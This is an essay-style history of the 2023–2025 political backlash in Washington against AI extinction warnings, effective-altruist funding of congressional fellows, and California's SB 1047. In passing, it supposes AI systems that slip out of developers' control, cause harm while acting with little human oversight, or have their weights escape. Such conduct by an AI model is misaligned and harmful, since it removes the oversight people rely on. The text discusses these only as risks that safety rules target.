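# The Washington backlash against AI "doomers" and effective altruism, 2023–2025

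## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the arguments against them

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction. In 2023 prominent researchers and company heads gave that warning to the US government, and groups with funding from donors in the effective altruism movement helped bring it to Congress. A backlash followed from journalists, researchers concerned with civil rights, investors and technology companies, joined in 2025 by the White House. Its main episodes were Politico's reporting on donor-funded fellows in congressional offices, a campaign by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others against a California safety bill, and attacks on effective altruists by Trump administration officials. The critics often disagreed about what the government should do, but they drew on the same few arguments, which were in print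 by the end of 2023.

### The warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No moratorium followed. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggests "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. A licence here means government permission to build or release a model. He also told Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency able to grant such licences and to "take that license away", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Senator Lindsey Graham liked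 the idea and compared it to the licensing of nuclear power plants. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not support it. Her company wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and no new agency.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired that hearing, quoted an old line of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was.

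Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its signature page, *Statement on AI Risk*, also lists Bill Gates and Congressman Ted Lieu. Meta's leaders and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, did not sign, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement gave no mechanism, date or policy, so people who would have disagreed about licensing could all sign it.

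That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed AI Insight Forums with executives, researchers and advocates, including one on "doomsday scenarios". Fidutam, a civil society group with more than 1,500 members, addressed the dispute over priorities in its written *AI Insight Forum Statement*, telling Congress that work on current problems would also contribute to long-term safety.

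### Effective altruism and FTX

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers and American charity analysts who wanted to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its early recommendations included malaria nets. Part of the movement then applied the same reasoning to AI. Human extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent every later generation from existing, so on this view even a small cut in its probability could do more good than a great many nets, and hardly anyone was working on it. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, became the largest funder of AI safety work. Another big donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had set out to get rich in order to give the money away.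 FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The movement had held him up as a model, and its opponents could now invoke him in arguments about AI. The movement's wealth also bothered people who had no objection to long-term thinking. AlgorithmWatch, a European civil society group that takes long-term risks seriously, complained in 2025 that effective altruism and longtermism, a related philosophy focused on the future, "receive outsized resources".

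### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the best-known case that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in Scientific American in August 2023. They begin with harms that have already happened, including wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that AI companies prefer to talk about a hypothetical apocalypse, and that corporate laboratories produce research that steers regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Their main example is the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call "toothless".

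Hanna works at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members had been saying this since the moratorium letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* blamed "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, dismissed the May statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", as quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the fast.ai website the day after the May statement, argued instead that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have been shutting down their data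 centres.

Brauner and Chan (2023) reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that a government can attend to both kinds of risk. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes the same reply in *Big bang, low bar* and adds that responsible regulation has to deal with both anyway, though he concedes that time and money are finite. Whether attention to one reduces attention to the other is therefore an empirical question.

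Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Except for a control group that read nothing, participants read five news headlines with their opening text. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and another only about benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten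 years, and how significant they would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas under the distraction hypothesis concern about those harms should have fallen. The increase was 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, where it did not survive correction for multiple tests. One result from the second study fit the hypothesis better. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third study, which had a larger sample, did not find this drop. Its participants also thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential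 ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The distraction argument is weak as a claim about newspaper readers. But Hanna and Bender were mostly complaining about regulators, and a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, while survey respondents can report many worries at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. The May 2023 hearing is slight evidence against distraction in Congress. Blumenthal opened with disinformation, housing discrimination and voice-cloning fraud, Marsha Blackburn asked about songwriters' copyright, and Amy Klobuchar asked about false polling-place information. But that was one hearing, and it took place before the extinction statement came out.

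There is also some reason to doubt that extinction warnings hold enough public attention to crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more in response to messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Bender was still making the distraction argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

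### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published a 7,000-word essay a week after the extinction statement. He wrote it, he said, because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. The central argument of Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, concerns regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. It borrows an old idea from economics and runs roughly as follows:

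1. Campaigns for restrictive laws attract two kinds of people. "Baptists" sincerely believe that the restriction will prevent a disaster, as many supporters of alcohol prohibition did. "Bootleggers" expect to profit from it, as the sellers of illegal liquor did.
2. In AI, the Baptists are the people who believe in the danger. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source developers, who give their software away.
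3. The bootleggers usually win, because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are not. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger.
4. AI regulation will therefore end in a cartel of government-approved companies.

None of these steps is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Bootleggers made fortunes from Prohibition, for example, but alcohol still damaged people's livers. Andreessen more or less admits the point, since he says that the Baptists serve as cover for the bootleggers even when the Baptists are right.

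The argument does give a reason to examine how a rule is designed. According to GeekWire, Altman told the senators that oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. Such a licence would burden OpenAI first and leave small startups alone, but it might protect OpenAI later if a challenger needed approval from regulators whom OpenAI already knew well. Altman said he too opposed regulatory capture, as Fortune (2023) reported. IBM spoke against the licensing agency, although the capture argument implies that a large incumbent should have welcomed it. The capture charge was plausible in 2023, but the hearing alone could not establish it.

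Andreessen weakens his case when he writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger as well, which would make nearly every professional safety researcher a profiteer. By that standard, he is also a profiteer, on the other side of the debate, since TIME reported that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people "a profound category error", because AI is not alive and so has no goals. That conclusion is hasty, since a chess program is not alive either and still chooses moves in order to win. His better point is that people who believe in the danger should say what evidence would prove them wrong, and at what point they would know that danger was near. But he soon returns to their motives, and describes AI risk as an apocalyptic cult with wealthy donors, "including,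 until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried".

### Lost progress and the race with China

Andreessen's second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, leaves much less room for regulation than the capture argument, which allows some as long as the wrong people do not write it. Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that technology is the only lasting source because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

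The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints". The first two are the pseudonymous accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the leading voices of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. This online movement began in 2022, took its name as a jab at effective altruism, and wants developers to build AI as fast as they can. The manifesto also lists ideas as enemies, starting with "existential risk" and including "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" a few places later. It therefore attacks the field of researchers like Hanna and Bender as well as the doomers they had been criticising.

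Andreessen discusses China mostly in the June essay. In it, he calls Chinese dominance in AI the technology's "single greatest risk" and proposes that American companies build as fast as possible, following Ronald Reagan's Cold War principle of "We win, they lose."

The claim about lives is a serious one, because delay would lead to deaths if AI turns out to be good at medicine. But those deaths have to be weighed against the danger of extinction, and Andreessen avoids the comparison only by treating the chance of extinction as zero. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI will one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a safety rule delays this by a year. Six million more people would die. But if the same rule lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives in expectation, since eight billion people are alive. These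 figures are invented, and different ones could change the result.

Price argues that nobody is entitled to that much confidence. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude ceiling for a risk to the whole species. The standard objection is that such a rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a vast catastrophe with a tiny probability. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are not tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent. The respondents know the field, but their estimates are guesses, with no track record to check them against.

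The China argument also depends on how large the danger is. Losing a technological race to an authoritarian state may well be the larger worry if the danger is small, but if developers cannot control the systems they build, it matters much less which country builds them first. Graham raised China at the May hearing while arguing for a licensing agency, and Altman agreed that any standards would need global effect, so the rivalry was not by itself an argument against regulation.

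### Prediction, messengers and rules

Within a few pages, Andreessen attacks the claim that AI might kill everyone, the people who make it, and the laws they want. Much of the later debate also mixes these targets, so it helps to separate them. Critics of the prediction deny that extinction is likely, or that anyone can usefully forecast it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues that the unknowns multiply so fast as forecasts reach further ahead that planning around them is impractical. Critics of the messengers target their money, motives or character, for example by talking about cults or Bankman-Fried. Critics of the rules object to what a licence or a safety requirement would do to companies, researchers and users.

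People combine these arguments in various ways. Montgomery opposed a new agency without disputing that AI could be dangerous. Hanna and Bender reject the extinction prediction and distrust the people making it, but they want stronger regulation than Andreessen would accept, aimed at other harms. A person can also fear extinction and think licensing is a bad remedy without contradiction.

Attacks on the people who gave the warnings are the hardest arguments to weigh. Price regards contempt for people who give unwelcome advice as a danger sign in any institution that manages risk, and thinks good procedures should filter it out. He makes an exception for attacks that bear on the credibility of the advice. Funding can affect that credibility if a donor's choices determine which experts a legislator hears, as critics complained about the fellows in Congress.

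## Politico's reports on funded congressional fellows, and the industry lobbying that followed

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was using a small nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to pay for more than a dozen AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

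In Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described where the fellows worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan for licensing AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

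### How the fellowships worked

Congress has very few AI specialists. As late as October 2026, no House member appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI, according to Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...* (2026). Fellowships fill the gap at no cost to the office. An outside organisation chooses, trains and pays a specialist, who works in a congressional office for a year or two. Lazzaro says this is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover such salaries. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has been sending scientists to Congress as fellows since 1973, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation pays for fellows in health policy.

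Open Philanthropy started its fellowship program under its own name in 2021. Remco Zwetsloot ran the program and then turned it into Horizon. Zwetsloot, a political scientist, had worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months and had helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000.

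The first cohort cost Open Philanthropy $2,869,940. Of its 15 fellows, ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and only two to Congress, one in Heinrich's office and one with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, fellows on Capitol Hill could expect to draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions.

Much larger sums went to institutions. CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND, a think tank that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, $5.5 million in 2023 and another $10.5 million that October, both for work on emerging technology. It gave RAND a further $14 million for biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend all of this money at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director, and he sat on Horizon's board.

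### The charges and the replies

Many of the people Bordelon interviewed saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The $30 million was a grant made when OpenAI was only a nonprofit, so it bought no shares. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was an ordinary investment, and rules that favoured the company could have made it more valuable. He and Tuna have pledged to give away most of their fortune, so personal enrichment is not a very convincing motive. Friendship, marriage and shared beliefs could still have made the funders too trusting of the two companies.

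Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions, passes none on to its fellows, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Regarding fellows who came from AI companies, he said that some former employees are quite critical of those companies. The New American, a magazine of the John Birch Society, picked up the story the next day and reported that Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, denied that the foundation had a say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed people.

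The recruitment notices make that denial less reassuring. In its call for the first cohort, Open Philanthropy listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" among the main things it would look for. A year later, Open Philanthropy (2022) asked instead for alignment with its priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". Zwetsloot may well have run the programme without interference, but a donor has little need to interfere if the programme already selects people who share its priorities. A health foundation also looks for fellows who care about health, though, and someone who worries about engineered pandemics or runaway AI could hold almost any view on licensing.

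The charge of concealment is weaker. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but the foundation had advertised the fellowship on a public forum, and its website named every fellow in the first cohort and their host. The foundation was not very open about Congress, since the 2022 notice listed ten of the first cohort's hosts but neither of the congressional ones. A visitor to a senator's office would also have had no obvious way to know who paid the aide they were meeting. Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* profile show 2024 gifts of $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for other donors, whose names do not appear.

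Bordelon also reported fears that the network would "divert Congress from more immediate rules" on technology companies, a version of the distraction argument applied to staffing. Zwetsloot answered that fellows and their hosts chose what to work on. One fellow had helped run the government's free Covid test programme, and others had audited AI tools for equity. One of the first 15 went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. These examples come mostly from Horizon, and they don't show what the fellows in the Senate worked on. Still, nobody seems to have named a bill or hearing on present harms that an office dropped because of its fellow, which would be needed to prove distraction.

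The last charge concerned licensing. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies how to audit algorithms, told Bordelon that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it "concentrates existing monopolies". Raji wanted more regulation of AI, as did several other critics quoted in the article, who were thinking of discrimination and other harms that AI was already causing. But her argument about monopolies overlaps with Andreessen's argument about regulatory capture, which he was using to oppose nearly all AI regulation.

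There was good reason to think that people in this network favoured licensing, since RAND had itself put a licensing proposal to Congress. It is less clear whether the fellows moved any senator toward it. Altman had publicly recommended licences in May 2023, at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so Blumenthal did not need an aide from OpenAI to bring him the idea. The other three senators, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, joined Schumer in May 2024 in publishing a "roadmap" for AI policy that asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development and proposed no licensing regime. This suggests that if the fellowships were meant to obtain licences, they failed in three of the four offices.

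Bordelon documented who funded the fellows, how much they gave, and where the fellows worked, but largely inferred influence from that access. The suspicion was reasonable, because a Senate aide who is the only person in the office who understands AI can shape a great deal without leaving evidence of it.

In December, Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress. They did so through the AAAS, a respected scientific society, much as Open Philanthropy funded fellows through Horizon. The companies had a more direct commercial interest in AI policy than Open Philanthropy did, so anyone who objects to Open Philanthropy's funding as a conflict of interest should object at least as strongly to theirs.

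### RAND, Biden's order and the House Science Committee

Later that December Bordelon reported on the executive order on AI that Biden had signed on 30 October. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and the results of their safety tests to the government. According to Politico, RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, mainly for the section containing those requirements. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported that a RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to do research and share it. RAND's influence on the order is much better documented than any by the fellows, since Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped. The order did not, however, create the licences that RAND had proposed.

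On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute under the order. All six led the committee or one of its subcommittees, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They had learned that the institute might fund research by outside organisations, and they wanted to know how it would choose them. They complained that AI safety findings are often "self-referential and lack the quality that comes from revision" after outside criticism, and that the field lacks agreed definitions, as quoted in Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

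Accounts of the backlash describe the episode as a challenge to a planned grant for RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented it as a warning about groups like RAND, but Nextgov's article does not mention RAND. The passages Nextgov quotes are about scientific merit and transparency and would apply to any recipient.

The signatories were not trying to stop the government from working on AI safety. Ten weeks later, three of them, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrats Haley Stevens and Zoe Lofgren, asked for an extra $10 million for the same institute. Lieu also signed the request, according to Stevens's office (*Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). MeriTalk reported that Obernolte has since announced a bill to make the institute permanent under its new name, the Center for AI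 Standards and Innovation. He and his colleagues distrusted a body of research, or at least wanted it checked, and were willing to fund better research.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used Bordelon's reporting in an argument about censorship. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), which cited two of the Politico articles in its footnotes, Cruz argued that the Biden administration wanted to regulate AI in order to censor speech, that RAND had helped it censor social media, and that NIST would write "woke AI 'safety' standards". He also repeated the charge that the order protected established AI companies.

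Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, but according to Anthropic, Matheny had left it the previous December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Raji and the other academic critics had worried that Open Philanthropy's network would weaken regulation of present harms. Cruz cited the same network as a reason to distrust regulation, including efforts against disinformation that many of those critics would have supported.

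### The lobbyists

Fellows are not lobbyists, and Horizon's staff did not lobby for bills, but other AI safety groups began lobbying a little later. In February 2024 Bordelon reported that two nonprofits with billionaire backing had begun to lobby Congress directly about the risk of human extinction from AI. They were the Center for AI Policy and an arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Schonauer (2024), in *Trending*, repeated the word "doomsayers" from Politico's headline and reported that many critics saw the effort as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. The accusation seems odd, because the Center for AI Policy was asking for strict regulation of the largest developers.

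Three months later Bordelon reported that an opposing coalition was winning against them. He named IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the political network of Charles Koch, the libertarian industrialist. Their interests differed. Meta and IBM released models that anyone could download, which a licence might have restricted. Nvidia sold the chips, Andreessen Horowitz invested in startups, and Koch's groups oppose most regulation of business. They shared the message that fears of an AI apocalypse were overblown and that heavy rules would give China an advantage.

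Counts of lobbyists give some idea of the imbalance:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets | Organisations lobbying on AI | 460 in 2023, up more than 190% in a year; 462 in 2024 |
| Public Citizen | Pairings of a lobbyist with a client on AI | 1,552 in 2022; 3,410 in 2023 |
| Public Citizen | Individual lobbyists working on AI | 2,136 in 2023; more than 3,500 in 2025 |

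The OpenSecrets figures appear in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The others come from Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* and, for 2025, its *Generative Influence*, which put the total at a quarter of all federal lobbyists. All of these counts cover everyone who reported AI as an issue, however little time they spent on it, including lobbyists for the safety groups themselves and for organisations with no opinion about extinction.

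The Center for AI Policy reported $483,720 in lobbying expenses between December 2023 and early 2025, according to Legis1, or roughly $360,000 a year. The total may be somewhat higher, since Legis1 describes only in-house staff and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* record lists four other people. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures, or about 190 times as much per year. That sum covered all their lobbying, including on antitrust and taxes, so the gap on AI alone was smaller, though surely still very large.

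Lobbying reports do not capture the full reach of the safety side, however. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for emerging technology in 2023 alone, and Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. This spending was not legally lobbying, but it paid for research and advice that reached officials before many companies had hired anyone to argue against it. In 2023 the donors' network was unusually strong among the experts Washington consulted, but it was never as strong among lobbyists, and the companies could hire more of those quickly.

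### Why lawmakers cooled

The May 2024 article presented cooler remarks from Lieu, Obernolte and Young as a sign that the industry's campaign was working. Lieu's change was the most striking because he had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. He explained it by saying that nobody had specified what the harm would be.

Lobbying is a plausible but unproven explanation for the stalled AI bills. Thousands of people were paid to talk to Congress about AI, and both lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the industry's campaign was why the bills had stalled. But lobbyists have an interest in advertising their success, and Congress has failed to pass many technology bills that AI companies played no part in stopping. The timing also fits only loosely. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, when alarm about extinction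 was at its height, and hardly changed in 2024, when lawmakers were becoming less concerned. The companies may have lobbied harder or with better arguments in 2024, which a count of organisations cannot measure.

Lieu's own explanation is plausible. The statement he signed didn't describe how AI would kill anyone, and legislators need a specific harm to write rules against. He also kept supporting work on safety. He asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and backed a bill for an AI "kill switch" in 2026, which suggests the industry had not talked him out of worrying. Obernolte's record is similar. The House Science Committee made a complaint close to Lieu's, about weak evidence and unsettled definitions, five months before Politico described the industry as winning.

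Other members identified the specific harms that Lieu had asked for. In April 2024, Republican Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Their options included licensing, even though talk of extinction was supposedly losing its audience at the time.

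Talk of extinction probably did put some lawmakers off. It supplied the word "doomsayer", and it left sympathetic members such as Lieu with a conclusion about the danger but no specific mechanism of harm to legislate against. But the companies had reasons to fight licensing whatever argument its supporters used. IBM opposed a licensing agency in May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared and five months before Bordelon wrote about the fellows. Raji's objection to licensing was likewise about who could afford to comply.

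Later events favour Lieu's explanation over the lobbying one, though not decisively. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025. Sludge (2026) reported that in early 2026 the super PAC Leading the Future, which raises money to influence elections, had $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Yet that September a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", in a letter quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). They faced far more industry money than Lieu had in 2024, but they could also cite actual incidents. However, signing a letter carries little risk, and the industry's lobbyists mainly work to stop bills.

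## The defeat of California's SB 1047

While AI bills stalled in Congress, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, tried to regulate the largest AI developers through California law. He published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, and Wiener meant the bill to bind any developer that did business in the state, wherever it was based. Without a federal law, California's rules would in practice have applied nationwide. The bill therefore drew in investors, AI companies and members of Congress who rarely comment on state bills. Wiener told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division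 is."

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models whose training both used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Wiener said in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet used that much computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (adjusted it with further training) took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

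The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how they would test it for dangers. Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and from 2026 they also had to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity and purpose of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

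Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale if a model acting with limited human oversight caused it by doing something that would be a serious crime for a person. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

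Apart from employees who suffered retaliation, only the state Attorney General could sue under the bill. To fine a developer, the Attorney General had to show that a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that it posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations, so a developer that had spent $100 million on computing power risked a fine of about $10 million for a first violation. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and could ask for an injunction before any harm occurred. Wiener had told investors in July that the state could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, which made his bill sound narrower than it was.

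He accepted major amendments in August. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), they removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety and abolished a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied in negligence cases. The amended bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, mainly to approve changes to the thresholds.

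In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping to draft and promote it. An analysis by the California Senate lists three sponsors of SB 1047: Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that had organised the extinction statement, so the bill was associated with doomers from the start. The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, not human extinction. The provisions closest to the fear of losing control of AI were the clause on models acting with limited oversight and the duty to report the "escape" of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. People who feared extinction would have wanted both provisions, but others could support them too.

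### Objections to the rules

Marc Andreessen had called AI risk an apocalyptic cult, but the 14-page letter that Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener on 2 August mentions neither extinction nor effective altruism. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill would burden startups, expose founders to criminal charges, interfere with interstate commerce and duplicate existing laws against bioweapons and hacking.

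Some of this was right about the text at the time. Ramaswamy pointed out that the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, including those a developer had released and no longer controlled. Wiener had insisted that it did not cover those models, and the final text limited the duty to models in the developer's control. The criminal penalties and the phrase "reasonable assurance", which Ramaswamy called vague, were also removed in August.

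Other parts of the letter were weak. Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but his evidence was that some had raised that much from investors. He also counted three existing models as above the fine-tuning threshold, though the figures he used were for the computing power needed to train them from scratch. And a law against making bioweapons punishes the person who makes one, but doesn't require a developer to check whether its model would help.

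Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, went further and falsely wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie under oath, not just a wrong prediction about a model. He also denied that the bill would ban open-source releases, or that companies could escape it by leaving California. Andreessen Horowitz replied that executives would have to swear to risk estimates that nobody could make precisely, so their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger. That is a sensible worry about paperwork, but it doesn't justify telling founders they might go to prison.

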